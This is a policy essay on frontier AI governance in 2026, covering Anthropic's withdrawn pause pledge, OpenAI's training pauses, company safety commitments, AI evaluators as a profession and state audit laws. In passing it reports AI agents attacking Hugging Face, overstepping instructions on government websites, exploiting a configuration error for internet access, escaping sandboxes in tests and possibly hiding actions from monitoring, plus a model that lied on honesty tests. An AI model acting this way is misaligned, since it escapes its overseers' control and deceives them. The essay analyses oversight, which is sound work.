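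Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm follower as someone who prefers to comply if enough others do. Apart from its exception, Anthropic's old pledge was closer to a personal conviction, while its new policy amounts to an offer to follow a norm. Rivals would find it hard to take up the offer, because Anthropic can rarely be confident about the tests rivals run in private.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the decision in an announcement published the same day. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the tests left it unsure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

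Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, it doubted that one company could meet the requirements it had planned for more capable models. The research institute RAND had described meeting its own highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

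Company representatives also stressed competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

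These reasons fit Oliver's scheme fairly well. Inconclusive tests and the growing burden of compliance were functional pressures. The change in the political climate was a political pressure, since Anthropic had hoped that governments would require the same of all developers. There is much less sign of social pressure, because the company still described the policy's purpose in much the same terms.

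Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting to those capabilities could have meant a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky didn't believe that the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pledge can bias the tests it depends on, and dropping it could make companies more honest about the results. The same pressure would arise wherever a test result has expensive consequences, so his point is also an argument for letting someone outside the company judge the results.

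### Was it a broken promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Two researchers had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced and explained the revision, so it didn't violate the policy by changing it. But the pledge was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing became painful, and it loses most of that value if the company can cancel it for that reason. Anthropic made the change even before then, writing that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, had not yet arisen.

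California's law did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its commitments. According to Gallagher, the company's separate compliance framework defines tiers of risk but contains no binding safeguards. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, where the company could change them more freely.

The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February, as many as in the previous two and a half years. The number of revisions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser, but staff will find it hard to take its terms for granted when the terms change about once a month.

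### OpenAI's pauses

Developers paused training in 2026, even though the most famous promise to do so was no longer in place. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had halted its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company paused in September for the second time in three months.

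Accounts of the second pause differ on its cause. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found digital keys to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

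OpenAI had said it would not resume training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

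OpenAI itself decided when its condition had been met. Later in October, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

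These pauses are weak evidence of a norm, because a norm would require developers to expect each other to pause. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that politicians and technology experts were urging developers to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace. But OpenAI's condition for resuming concerned its own safeguards, not what anyone else did.

The pauses are better described as responses to incidents. OpenAI stopped work after something had gone wrong, looked for the cause, fixed what it found and started again. It said it expected to need more pauses as the technology develops. If it follows the same steps after future incidents, they could become routine, but two pauses are too few to tell.

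Anthropic's pledge was more demanding because it would have required a halt based on a test result, before any harm occurred, for as long as the safeguards took to develop. OpenAI's example shows that a leading developer can stop for 11 days without a promise from its competitors to do the same, but it is weak evidence of whether a company could stop for a year.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the companies could show they had kept them. Its approach comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers each year on 100 indicators, from training data and computing power to the effects of their models on society.

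The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. A company got one point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. These six were also among the first to sign and include some of the largest technology companies, so membership may not explain their higher average.

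| Commitment or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 92% on average |
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 companies |
| Share non-public safety information with government | 2 of 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |

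The average score for watermarking, the highest for any commitment, overstates how well the companies did. Many got full marks because they didn't make audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights, the worst result, as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be correct, since 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks, which makes an average above 21% impossible. But a zero means only that a company had published no evidence. A company might reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its most valuable files, and only one of the eight commitments involved a promise to report publicly.

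The two results on sharing information are more revealing because they belong to the same commitment. Every company had joined a forum, since membership of a government-run consortium was enough to earn the point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for giving the government non-public information. Their agreements let the government test their models directly, which is a much harder step than joining a consortium.

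The study scored each company once, so it can't show whether any of them improved or slipped after signing. It also can't show that the commitments caused what the companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards such reporting, and companies would presumably have advertised their models anyway.

### Changes with less publicity

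Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of the frameworks that two companies revised in 2025, and found changes. In February, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify the police immediately in some cases to "may notify".

Google DeepMind removed details from its commitments. It replaced an example that partly defined one threshold, a doubling of the rate of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, with a reference to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification. Both may have kept or improved their internal practices, but outsiders could check less than before.

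A company can also weaken a commitment without changing its wording, by interpreting it in its own favor. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models, according to Gallagher. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it argued that certain safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on such cases, so these are probably among the worst examples and can't show how often companies do this.

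### What the companies kept

Some commitments held. Anthropic activated its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and promised in version 3.0 to maintain or improve them. Its governance commitments also stayed similar. The table compares these with commitments that weakened. The entries on cost and visibility are rough judgements.

| Commitment | Outcome | Cost of keeping it | Visible to outsiders? | Harder if rivals don't do it? | Was it someone's job? |
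|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Dropped | Possibly enormous | Very | Yes | Yes, a named officer |
| Anthropic: protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept | Reasonable, by its own account | Partly | A little | Presumably several teams |
| All 16 White House signatories: report what models can do | Kept | Low, and it helps sales | Very | No | Presumably |
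| xAI: have outsiders test safeguards | Weakened | Moderate | Partly | A little | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind: name the bodies that decide on safety | Weakened | Almost none | Yes, to careful readers | No | Yes, three councils |

The burden of each commitment explains most of this pattern. Companies kept the commitments that were manageable or useful to them, and Anthropic dropped the promise that could have lost it its place at the frontier. Google DeepMind's councils are the exception, since naming them took little effort. The company may have wanted freedom to reorganize, or to give critics fewer details to hold it to.

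Cost and dependence on rivals are hard to separate, because a pause is expensive largely when competitors don't join it. But if rivals are the problem, a law binding every developer could bring the pledge back, whereas a safeguard that is simply expensive would remain so under any law. Anthropic's reasons mostly concern rivals, but RAND's doubts about the highest security standard concern what the whole industry couldn't yet do.

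Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause even though it was the best-known commitment in the table. Publicity may have affected how it did so. Anthropic published a long explanation, while xAI and Google DeepMind made less noticeable changes without one. The contrast could also reflect other differences between the companies.

Having a responsible executive did not preserve the pledge either. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic clearly had an executive in charge of AI risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models. The officer could insist that colleagues follow the policy, but changes to it needed the board's approval. Once the board accepted version 3.0, the officer's job was to carry out that version instead.

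## Is there a profession that could carry safety requirements inside AI companies?

An accountant whose manager asks her to sign false accounts can refuse and point to rules her employer didn't write. Her professional body may expel her if she signs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was in a weaker position, because the company's board could replace the policy the officer enforced. If the people who test AI models belonged to a profession, a company that wanted to cut its tests would have to overrule staff who also answered to an outside professional body.

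### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists once defined professions mainly by a list of features. Harold Wilensky, in "The Professionalization of Everyone?" (1964), described a typical order in which occupations acquire them. People start doing the work full time, set up training, found an association, win legal protection and adopt a formal code of ethics. Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that this approach neglects competition between occupations. For him, a profession applies fairly abstract knowledge to particular cases and has a "jurisdiction", an accepted claim to control some kind of work. Abstract knowledge matters because rivals can easily copy a technique, but adapting it to new problems takes an understanding of why it works. An occupation can claim jurisdiction before the public, in law or in the workplace, and may succeed in one and fail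 in another.

Members of the occupation also need to be able to refuse an employer if they are to carry a safety requirement, because a code of ethics is of little use to an evaluator who can lose her job for following it.

Several groups at frontier developers do work that might develop into a profession. In-house evaluators measure what a model can do, and red-teamers try to make it misbehave so that engineers can fix the flaws. Policy and compliance staff match the company's practices to the law and its own framework. Outside evaluators such as METR do similar work, and much more public evidence exists about them than about the companies' own staff.

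### Who controls the work

Evaluators have had the most success with the public. As recently as August 2026, they worked in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). By October, nearly 30 countries had supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. About three in four Californians had said in a survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

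Outside assessors have a weaker claim in the workplace. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' own account of the process. Internal teams first assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders may confirm the results or add expertise "where appropriate". The developer therefore decides when outsiders have any work to do, which falls short of a jurisdiction in Abbott's sense.

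### Shared knowledge, training and a code

Evaluators have started to write down shared methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for new outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). It focuses on existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions, because newcomers will probably start with those.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists principles that would suit any careful evaluator. Evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, check transcripts for faults, and decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. But UK AISI also reports that the network was still working on how to make evaluations comparable and how to bring out a model's full capabilities. If a model fails a chemistry test, for example, the evaluator has to judge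 whether it lacks the ability or whether better prompting would have revealed it. A profession could claim this kind of judgement as its own once its members agreed enough about it to call a colleague's judgement wrong.

A common training is harder to design because the work is so broad. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also call for auditors to examine incentives inside the company. Medicine is just as broad, but doctors share a basic education before they specialize. The staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* included software engineers, product managers and researchers. That study covers AI ethics work in general, but evaluators probably come from at least as many backgrounds, and for now employers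 decide who is qualified.

There are drafts of what might become a code for AI evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator who ignores these proposals doesn't lose the right to practise, as a doctor or an accountant might for breaking their profession's code.

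### Could an evaluator refuse?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

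Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. An established profession would probably have rules on what its members may tell an outside reviewer, and people other than the employer could have used those rules to judge the dismissals. California's whistleblower law doesn't clearly fill this gap, because it protects reports to the authorities and METR is a private organization.

Refusing is also easier for someone who can find similar work elsewhere. The field seems small, though the available counts are unreliable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 work specifically on safety. A film is weaker evidence than a labour survey, and much safety research isn't evaluation.

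People move between developers, governments and research groups. The Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and colleagues lists 18 writers and advisers and notes which of them had since changed jobs. One had gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents. These are mostly policy specialists, and one paper's contributors are not a representative sample. Such moves could spread a common idea of good practice, but the prospect of moving also gives people a reason not to offend a future employer.

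### What the open letters show

Employees of AI firms published an open letter in July 2026, so at least some of them are willing to take a public position together. Speaking collectively is a first step towards a profession, because an evaluator who objects alone is easy to overrule. But a letter doesn't show that the signatories agree on what a good test is, or that any of them would refuse to approve a bad one. We also can't infer from it what colleagues who didn't sign think.

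A letter of September 18 came closer to a code, because it set conditions for doing the work. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted frontier developers not to own or govern the evaluators' organizations, give them other significant business or make any payment depend on their findings. Jefferson Public Radio describes what is probably the same letter, by then with more than 200 signatures, and adds that the researchers wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff. However, many signers were researchers rather than working evaluators, and none could stop an evaluator from accepting worse terms.

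### The law creates an auditor

California has begun to provide some of what the occupation lacks. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that his office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

The first, AB 1405, will bar anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies business details, any certifications it holds and a standard operating procedure. Registration requires no examination or degree, but the people an auditor assigns must together have the necessary skills. The state can remove a registered auditor who breaks the rules.

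The second, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary tier. The state will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version would have set up a commission to publish both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

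Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant to the case, though not conclusive. That gives developers a reason to buy audits. Judges could also use the provision to defer to an audit without examining its findings, as they sometimes did with employers' grievance procedures.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires an independent third party to audit every year whether a covered developer complies with its own safety framework (National Law Review, 2026). The public will see a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the full report. A mandate like this gives an occupation steady work that would be hard to build up otherwise. But an auditor may have little to report if the framework is vague.

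On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up the California laws. Mondaq (2026) gives both May and December 2027 as the registry's new date, while Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives only December. In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts to propose stronger measures. In November they recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

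Very little of this was in operation by December 2026.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Signed. Registry due by December 2027; the ban on unregistered auditors starts in January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Signed. Criteria for verification organizations due by May 2027 |
| California executive order | Experts' recommendations published on November 18; the legislature would have to act on them |
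| Illinois SB 315 | Signed. Audits start in January 2028 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR staff inside the company since October; other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Promised. In October the company said it was finalizing contracts |

Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", but 2028 looks more likely given the dates in the statutes.

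Abbott would probably notice that accountants also gain from these laws. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants already have training, a professional code and large firms. AI evaluators know far more about testing models, but accountants may take the legally required work before evaluators have organized as a profession.

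### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period and may be able to watch training, question staff and follow decisions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host them, and OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve whole reports but did redact confidential information.

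The terms Anthropic announced on October 15 were better for METR than these reports had suggested. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

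This arrangement gives METR some standing to disagree with Anthropic. But it depends on an agreement between the two, and Anthropic decides what terms each evaluator gets. METR would have a stronger position if other evaluators refused to accept weaker terms, as they might in an organized profession.

Reuters also reported a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The restriction would protect trade secrets but slow the spread of good practice. American nuclear managers learned a common standard partly by inspecting each other's plants.

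### The lesson of financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, argues that accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

Andersen's reputation was worth a great deal to it, yet the firm still approved Enron's accounts. It was also selling Enron other services, which could make an auditor reluctant to challenge a client. In 2002, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, but the companies still pay for their own audits. Reputation may protect the public even less in AI. Enron's false accounts came to light in 2001 and the company soon went bankrupt, but a poor audit of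 an AI model may go unnoticed because the dangerous capability it missed may never cause a disaster.

Auditors' income affects what they examine as well as what they conclude. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors tend to check an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself. Checking a system is cheaper and provokes fewer disputes. A covered AI audit under AB 1405 is also an audit of controls, so a registered auditor could do it competently without finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon. An auditing profession might then make the procedure permanent without anyone examining the models closely.

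Evaluators already show signs of this dependence. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so the pressure must come at least partly from its need for access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many other assessors are small and could easily become dependent on developers' money.

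California's rules deal with several of these pressures, though each leaves something open.

| Pressure on the auditor | California's rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a good result | Verification organizations can't accept it | The developer can pay a fixed fee and hire someone else next time |
| Checking one's own work | Auditors can't audit what they materially designed or ran | Next year's audit may cover repairs that the auditor suggested |
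| Hope of a job | No job talks with the developer during the audit | The auditor can join the developer soon afterwards |
| Loyalty to a former employer | A 12-month gap for people who had material responsibility for what is under audit | Former staff who did other work |
| Other business with the developer | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The state has to judge each relationship |

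An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 had a stricter employment rule for auditors, which would have stopped them from joining a developer for 12 months after auditing it. A 2025 State Assembly committee analysis described amendments to "further restrict the revolving door", but the enacted law has no such waiting period.

Accenture would be a good test of the rule on other business. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. Having both relationships seems hard to reconcile with the September letter, which opposed other significant commercial business. It is less clear whether this would break AB 1405, because embedded evaluation may not count as a covered audit.

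None of these rules stops a developer from choosing its auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic endorses pooled or government funding in the long term. The governor's experts suggested that California consider licensing auditors, with the power to revoke a licence, and assigning them to developers itself. Pooled funding wouldn't help much if developers still picked the evaluator, so assignment looks like the more direct remedy, though the state would need enough expertise to choose well.

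O'Shaughnessy warns that organizations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to achieve deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both may be right, since a law that forces a developer to give assessors access still can't make its staff volunteer what they know.

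That cooperation has to come from the in-house evaluators, and the new laws do little for them. AB 1405 defines an "AI auditor" as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so an employee who tests her own company's model gets no registration, code or professional protection from it. In finance, many of a company's own accountants belong to the same profession as its auditors, so they know what an auditor will object to and may object first. AI companies could develop something similar if in-house and outside evaluators had the same training and moved between the two kinds of job, but a strict limit on those moves would make this harder.

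## Should these requirements be built to last or to be revised?

People have little reason to train as AI auditors if the law that creates the work may lapse in three years. But if the law requires the wrong kind of audit, auditors who earn their living from those audits will help keep that requirement in place.

The sponsors of the main federal bill on frontier AI have proposed requirements both with and without an expiry date. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. Yet the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands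 in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, without the expiry date.

### The case for revision

Knowledge of AI risk changes quickly, and legislators' concerns change with it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no specific provision on AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to require disclosure and audits of such work, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

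Early rules will therefore contain mistakes. California's 2025 law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, which is one reason the law may not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. The federal bill, written about ten months later, drops that condition. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so lawyers could still argue about whether the term covers an agent that escaped from a test.

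The bill uses the same computing threshold as several state laws, and it may make its own mistake by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise that threshold but not lower it. This restriction protects smaller companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If models below the threshold became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

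Mistakes in rules also persist because people who benefit from the rules defend them. Auditors sell the required audits, compliance staff owe their jobs to the rules, and companies that have already paid to comply may welcome a burden on newcomers. The federal bill would license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers. It would also protect these organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. With a guaranteed market and that much legal protection, they would have good reason to oppose a redesign.

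These premises support changing a rule when better evidence appears, but they don't show that legislators' changes will follow the evidence. Reopening a law gives its opponents the same chance to change it as people who have found a flaw in it. Some of the rules' defenders may also be best placed to notice a flaw. An auditor who runs a test every month will probably see that it has stopped working before a legislator does.

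### Two laws revised before they applied

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI and the federal Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

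The legislature revised the 2024 law before any company had to comply with it. It had no record of what the law cost or prevented, so the revision can't have been a response to experience with the law in operation. The law may still have been badly designed, and people can sometimes see that from the text.

The European Union also delayed parts of its AI Act before companies had to comply with them. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. An amending law moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

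That is a fair reason to postpone, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. But the amendment entered into force on July 27, only six days before the original deadline. Companies that prepared on time had spent money earlier than competitors that waited, so some of them may wait next time. The delay applied to high-risk uses, not to the Act's separate duties for frontier models, but many of the same companies will have noticed it.

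### The case for durability

Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, and a law that bound every developer would remove that reason. A temporary law would remove it just as well until it expired, so competition is mainly an argument for binding every developer rather than for making the law permanent. The risk is that when the law comes up for renewal, companies that can no longer relax the rule for themselves can ask the legislature to relax it for everyone.

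Compliance also takes investment, which is easier to justify if the requirements don't change. The timetable in the July bill shows how short three years would be. Officials would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules for verification organizations. The largest developers could then wait up to a year after the first suitable organization was licensed before hiring one. If everyone used the time allowed, assessments would start about 18 months after enactment at the earliest. A three-year law on that timetable would lapse after about 18 months of assessments at most, perhaps before anyone had learned to do them well.

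Industry groups often ask for stability and uniformity together, but a single national rule that changed every year would be uniform without being stable. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

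Much of what a developer pays for to comply, such as biologists, secure computers and good records, would remain useful under a different rule because it can serve several kinds of test. Companies may therefore need advance notice of changes more than they need permanent rules. The federal bill would give them some notice, since a higher coverage threshold couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after officials published it.

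The argument for lasting requirements that bears most directly on professional practice is that staff won't build their work around a rule they expect to disappear. A manager who expects a testing requirement to lapse might hire a contractor for three years instead of training an employee, and leave the test off the permanent release checklist.

This is plausible, but the evidence from older fields is mixed. Scottish family doctors cut back much of the care that a payment scheme had rewarded once the payments ended, although the scheme had no announced end date. In the United States, former federal contractors kept changing whom they hired after a temporary hiring duty no longer applied to them. But those employers may have hoped to remain contractors while the duty applied, so the result doesn't show how they would have behaved under a duty with a fixed expiry date.

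### Do expiry dates lead to a real review?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In principle, this makes supporters show that the law is still worth keeping. Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which in 1998 barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers it a poor precedent for a broad freeze on AI laws because it covered one well-defined activity and had a sunset clause. But Congress extended the ban several times, revising the definition of internet access along the way, and made it permanent in 2016. State legislators who are told that a freeze on AI laws will last only three years have some reason to doubt it.

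Renewing a temporary law can be a routine step or a serious review. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the US government a temporary power to demand business records. Congress extended it for four years in 2011 without changing it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that officials had used the power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date forced Congress to make a decision both times, but in 2015 legislators also had a public scandal to respond to.

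Sometimes the law is left to expire. In 1994 Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. It is hard to tell from the expiry alone whether that reflected a judgement about the evidence or just a change in who held power.

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often sunset clauses produce a proper review. They suggest that the result of a review depends heavily on recent news. A testing duty that had prevented accidents without attracting attention could be more likely to lapse at renewal than one that had just failed in public.

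The FRONTIER Act applies a stricter expiry to emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by explaining in a new written finding, based on the facts at that time, why the danger continues. Congress, by contrast, can renew a statute by changing a date. Such a short expiry suits a restriction on one model better than a general duty to test, because it would make little sense to hire staff for a duty that might end every three months.

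### Who may revise the rules?

Federal law can override state law, which American lawyers call preemption. A federal AI law that did this would affect both how long the rules last and who can correct them. The sponsors have proposed three versions:

| Version | Do the developers' duties expire? | Which state rules would it block? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | After three years, unless renewed | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years, unless renewed |
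| July bill | No | New substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Indefinitely |
| November outline | Not announced | Those less protective than the federal law | Not announced |

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office said that the sponsors had reworked the draft over seven weeks to narrow its effect on state law. The bill does cover fewer subjects than the draft, which would also have affected California's law on disclosing training data and parts of its watermarking law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But the bill's limit on the states would last until Congress repealed it. In December, a critic was still attacking the bill for a three-year freeze that its July text doesn't contain.

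The July bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the blocked duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state might argue that a duty it had already enacted isn't "new". States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for minors.

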